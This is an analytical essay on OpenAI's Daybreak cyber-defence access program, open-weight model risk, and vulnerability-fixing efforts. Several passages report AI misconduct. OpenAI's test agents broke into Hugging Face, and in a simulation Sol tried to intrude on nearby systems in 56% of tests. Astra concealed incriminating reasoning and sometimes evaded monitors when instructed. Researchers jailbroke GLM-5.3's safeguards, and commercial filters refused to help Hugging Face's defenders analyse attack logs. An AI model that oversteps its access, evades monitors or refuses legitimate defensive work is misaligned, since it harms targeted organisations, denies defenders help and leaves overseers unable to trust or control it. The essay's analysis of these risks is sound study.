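The newest models include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical for cyber risk. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, the most advanced specialised model, requires further approval even within Red.

Individuals who want Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a hardware security key, a small physical device that makes a stolen password useless on its own. Organisations may have to describe their security work and the workspace they will use, and supply information that helps OpenAI decide whether to trust them. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. After approval, the looser settings stay off until someone turns them on, and users may apply them only to systems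 they own or have permission to test. OpenAI backs this rule with monitoring and legal declarations, but it can't easily confirm that users have permission to test every target.

The Red tier allows far more than Blue. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test that used requests for advanced work, such as combining several exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95.0% of the requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it was built from, completed 1.5% with normal safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. Blue therefore gives an advanced attacker very little extra help, and most of the danger of approving the wrong person comes from Red access. The test measured only whether the models responded, not how good the answers were.

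OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards carry risks from "misuse or misalignment". Identity checks can't solve misalignment, because an honest user can run an agent that goes beyond its instructions. OpenAI encourages approved users to have an automatic reviewer check risky actions before an agent takes them, and to keep agents away from live systems and the open internet.

In September, OpenAI opened Blue to every verified American government body, while access to Red still requires a request. By June, OpenAI had also extended trusted access abroad through partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and European Union institutions. In Ukraine, it is working with the Ministry of Digital Transformation. The Ukrainian government gets free access, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI надасть Україні систему Daybreak* (2026), which cites the BBC.

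### When filters shut out Hugging Face's defenders

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team wanted AI to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and malicious code. The team then used its own machines to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

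Fortune (2026) reported that the models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, so the case isn't direct evidence about OpenAI's filters, although those have to deal with the same problem. The agents that broke in ran on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that their refusals had been reduced for a test. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) points out that an American model attacked an American company and a Chinese model helped with the defence.

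Trusted access is meant for situations like this, and Blue now covers incident response. But Hugging Face would have needed approval before the attack, because a team with an intruder in its network can't wait for an application review. OpenAI added the company to the program only after the attack.

Even with approval, Hugging Face would have had to send its logs outside the company, and a company in the middle of a break-in may have good reasons to show them to nobody. By running GLM-5.2 itself, it kept the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials in it, in-house. OpenAI's scheme relies on seeing what approved users do, and in April OpenAI warned that it might limit access to permissive models for customers who want it to retain no data. It has since relaxed this a little. Approved customers can use GPT-6 Cyber without ordinary data retention if they set up a separate form of safety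 processing, but their logs still have to leave the company.

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an incident. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". That seems right for companies with the hardware and the staff. A rural hospital probably has neither, so getting approved in advance would be more realistic.

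### Who counts as a defender

Some outsiders see trusted access as gatekeeping. When the August tiers came out, The Stack, a technology news site, described Red's users as "the inner circle". In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI talked about democratising access but still required an extra application form for its best tools. Willison felt this wasn't very different from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations a model it had withheld from the public.

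OpenAI replies that it doesn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants to use clear, objective criteria and to automate the checks over time. Its ordinary tier of trusted access was more open than Glasswing, since individuals could apply. But OpenAI also weighs an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a judgement about importance and probably favours big, well-known organisations. Of the 17 participants that OpenAI listed in April, eight were banks or investment firms. The $1 billion subsidy, aimed at defenders with little money, partly corrects this.

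The identity check raises a separate privacy concern. Individuals submit a photo of a government-issued document, which an outside company, Persona, processes, as Willison noted. Some security researchers work under pseudonyms and would have to give their real names to at least two companies. OpenAI defends identity checks as a way to avoid arbitrary decisions about access, which addresses the charge of favouritism better than the privacy concern.

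Defenders who build their work around Daybreak also depend on OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI opened GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected defenders in May 2026 and will remove it from its API on 1 February 2027, less than nine months later. Existing individual users had until 1 October to meet the hardware-key requirement or lose access. Both decisions are defensible, but a small team would have to adapt to them.

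OpenAI has a partial answer to this. Codex Security can export its findings to other companies' systems, and the Defense Factory is designed to work with security tools an organisation already has, but the core models are still OpenAI's. OpenAI also benefits, since it expects participants to help it learn from real-world use. Similarly, InternetUA reported Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, as saying that technology companies have supported Ukraine partly out of altruism and partly for the valuable data and intelligence they get. But Ukraine already had AI tools from OpenAI's competitors, including Google, so it is less dependent on OpenAI than a small utility would be if its only capable model came with the subsidy.

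## Does help for defenders offset help to attackers?

OpenAI offers defenders the same skills that it tries to keep from attackers, so its approach only makes sense if defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, makes the fullest case for this in *The Defender's Window* (August 2026). He argues that AI will soon help attackers find flaws that have sat in systems for years, but that defenders can use it to fix those flaws first if they move quickly. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from later that month, makes the same case. More than 100 companies joined the warning, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026).

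Help for defenders could offset help to attackers even if OpenAI's models help attackers a good deal, because a patch keeps working for as long as people run the patched software, while a vulnerability is useless to an attacker once everyone has fixed it. But this argument requires that attackers are likely to get strong models even without OpenAI, and that defenders get them earlier and use the extra time to fix vulnerabilities. The help must also reach the organisations that are worst at defending themselves, and OpenAI's own models must not carry out the attacks.

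### Would attackers get strong models anyway?

They probably would. An attacker can run an open-weight model without anyone watching, and these models aren't far behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared them in October 2026 for the research group Epoch AI. The best was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

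GLM-5.3 compares better with US models at finding known vulnerabilities than at building exploits. On CyberGym, which tests finding known vulnerabilities, it scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests building exploits, it scored 54.4% against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Several models now score about 84% on CyberGym, so the test may have become too easy to separate them.

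GLM-5.3's safeguards are also weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. They wrote for Anthropic, a competitor, but they also noted that the model can help defenders. Attackers are already using open tools. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August, researchers at the security company Dream found that open-source AI agents had been used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

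In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned about AI-driven threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies accept that nobody can now keep powerful offensive AI from malicious users, and agreed with them.

OpenAI may contribute to this. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, and OpenAI has accused people associated with Moonshot AI of trying to copy its reasoning models. If copying explains much of the progress in open-weight models, then what OpenAI releases today affects what attackers can download half a year from now. Z.ai says GLM-5.3's cyber skills emerged during its own training. The measured lag can't show whether Z.ai copied other models, because it would be the same either way. So "attackers will get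 it anyway" is a good argument against expecting much from one company's restraint, but a weaker argument against all the leading companies slowing down together.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it would require very little if the other model were GLM-5.3. OpenAI doesn't seem to have used the clause so far, and it tightened its safeguards for its next model.

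### Do defenders get the capability first?

The Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyber capabilities. It addresses severe harm, by which OpenAI means an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Strong safeguards before release |
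| Critical | Find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal | Safeguards during development too, and a halt to development until OpenAI has specified them |

Models moved through these levels quickly. GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). OpenAI began planning as if every new model might reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and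 released GPT-6 Astra to the public two days later.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. So it built a new test from 20 serious flaws, disclosed that summer, in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a web page.

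It is hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule on halting development. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, it paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. In August it paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. The 2025 framework also says that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described changes to the framework as future work. OpenAI holds that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which is the framework's test for release.

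One of those safeguards is better refusals. On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. That cuts the share that gets through from 41% to 8.5%, but attackers can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed 83% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also runs classifiers outside the model and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

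The "defenders first" approach did not give defenders Astra months before the public got it on 3 September, so their advantage depends on the safeguards holding. At first, OpenAI offered Astra's advanced cyber skills only to a small group of testers, so most defenders didn't have them either. OpenAI accepted that this would block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

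A discovery announced on 5 December 2026 comes closer to giving defenders a real head start. In a joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Withholding these details gives defenders time to switch to newer standards, which the companies say are unaffected, but it also makes it harder for most organisations to know which systems to change first. And because two companies found the weaknesses independently, a third could too.

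### From finding flaws to fixing them

A head start helps defenders only if they use it to fix flaws. The most detailed public record comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's comparable effort, for which Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models find. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that by early November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. After seven months, maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

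That figure is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked it against Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 flaws as patched out of 5,087 reported, or about 12%. The ledger also leaves out flaws that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners find and fix in their own products. According to Anthropic, one release from a partner, the security company Palo Alto Networks, had over five times as many patches as usual. Many of the reports may also be too recent to have been dealt with. In early September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted only 2,096 reported flaws awaiting a fix, less than half the November number.

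However, the ledger gained only 15 fixes between those two counts, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). As Cornelißen notes, VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in the subject, but adding thousands of findings and only 15 fixes looks bad even allowing for that interest.

Much of the delay comes from checking. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic now lets maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, which moves the work to people who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 25 by November. Of those, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and the other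 six were minor. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

OpenAI's Patch the Planet, where experts check patches before submitting them, has a much better record, with over two-thirds accepted. Cornelißen's small project also checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. These figures aren't directly comparable with the ledger's, but they suggest that defenders would gain more from a few hundred checked patches than from thousands of unchecked reports.

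Attackers use only a small share of known flaws. In November 2026 the French technology site Clubic reported that the number of recorded vulnerabilities had more than doubled in a year, to over 100,000, while the share that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. Defenders who can pick out the dangerous flaws can therefore leave most of the others for later. But these figures also imply that the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400.

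Attackers have exploited two (about 0.5%) of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws aren't very useful to attackers. It could equally mean that defenders fixed them in time, which would be a success for Glasswing.

Fixing flaws can also help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped to users. The model used the fixes to find the flaws in the old version, and built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A user only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords. Programs like Daybreak produce more fixes, and each one that a project publishes before shipping it gives attackers a hint about the flaw. Shipping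 fixes faster would reduce this risk, at least for software that updates itself.

Brockman hopes that, in the longer term, models will write code with far fewer flaws and prove mathematically that important software is secure. If that works, defenders would no longer need to keep finding and fixing flaws before attackers exploit them. It would do little for the old software that organisations are running now.

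### Does the help reach the weakest organisations in time?

OpenAI wants defenders to use its $1 billion subsidy by early March 2027. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, one will match Astra between early March and early April. On that timeline, some of the money will be spent just as attackers get a comparable model with no effective safeguards, even if OpenAI meets its target. AISI's shorter estimate of the lag would put the earliest date in January. Spending the credits also won't fix systems by itself. A water utility, for example, still has to test each change and install it without interrupting supply.

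Astra may be the wrong reference point for the weakest organisations, though, because its Critical rating concerns well-protected targets. A small utility with unpatched software and weak passwords is vulnerable to much less capable models, including ones that attackers could download months ago, so its time to prepare may already have mostly run out.

But defending such an organisation doesn't require the best model either. Brockman asked ChatGPT, running the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, to check his personal website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 issues, including an insecure version of a common software library and settings that let others forge email from his address. It fixed them in about an hour. That's encouraging, but a static website is easy to change, and a failed fix there wouldn't disrupt a water supply. The open letter recommends cheaper models for broad checks and other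 protections around systems that can't be patched without disruption. A small utility will probably need a person to help with both.

When Microsoft uses a restricted model to fix Windows, every hospital that installs the update benefits indirectly, without applying for anything. This is a good argument for giving large vendors early access, even though doing so looks like favouring the strong. These fixes don't help organisations that are slow to install updates, which are often short of money and staff.

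### When OpenAI's own models attack

OpenAI's own models carried out the Hugging Face break-in, a case that doesn't fit the argument that help for defenders offsets help to attackers, which usually assumes that the developer supplies both sides. Brockman wrote that the incident "showed that we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models".

At the end of July, OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and moved the work into other teams. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* points out that the order of events doesn't prove a connection, but that OpenAI hasn't said who now signs off on these assessments. On paper, the Preparedness Framework has an internal safety group recommend whether to release a model, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

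OpenAI believes its normal production safeguards would have prevented the incident, based on tests it ran afterwards. Those safeguards were off because the test was measuring what the models could do. This is somewhat reassuring for customers, but developers have to test dangerous skills without safeguards, so every new model brings the same risk. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI's point about production safeguards, made before the suit, may not help it much there, since California could reply that the tests should have been equally well protected.

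OpenAI has since admitted that its monitoring hadn't covered every training and test run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all such runs with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it isolates risky work more strictly from the internet. In a simulation based on the incident, Sol tried to break into nearby systems in 56% of tests when its production safeguards were off, while Astra never tried.

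Astra is also harder to monitor, which makes that result less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI has mostly seen this under instruction, and it found Astra better behaved overall, but a model that attacks less often and hides its attacks better is not clearly safer to test.

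### OpenAI's commercial interest

OpenAI makes models that increase the danger and sells the tools it recommends for defending against them. Gizmodo's *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI* found it unsurprising that Brockman's ten steps for security teams include "buying more AI", though it conceded that he might be right. The advice also comes at a convenient time, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public.

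The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. AISI and the Five Eyes agencies, which don't sell models, also see attackers' capabilities rising quickly. Brockman tells readers to consider competitors' products too, and The Next Web credits him with publishing useful defensive advice for free. OpenAI also accepted real costs when it delayed Astra and paused training. Rivals signed the open letter, but that is weaker evidence of good faith because most of them also sell AI or security products.

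Commercial interest is more likely to affect which defences OpenAI emphasises. Most of Brockman's ten steps involve giving work to an AI agent. Yet when he describes how OpenAI protects itself, he writes that older controls such as isolating networks and limiting permissions will be "more important than ever". A related approach is to remove code and features nobody needs, which shrinks the attack surface, the parts of a system that an attacker can reach. The security researcher Halvar Flake called this "the one thing that reliably works" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*). AI can help with this too, as Anthropic's work on 25 open-source projects showed, but code that is no longer run doesn't need regular scanning.
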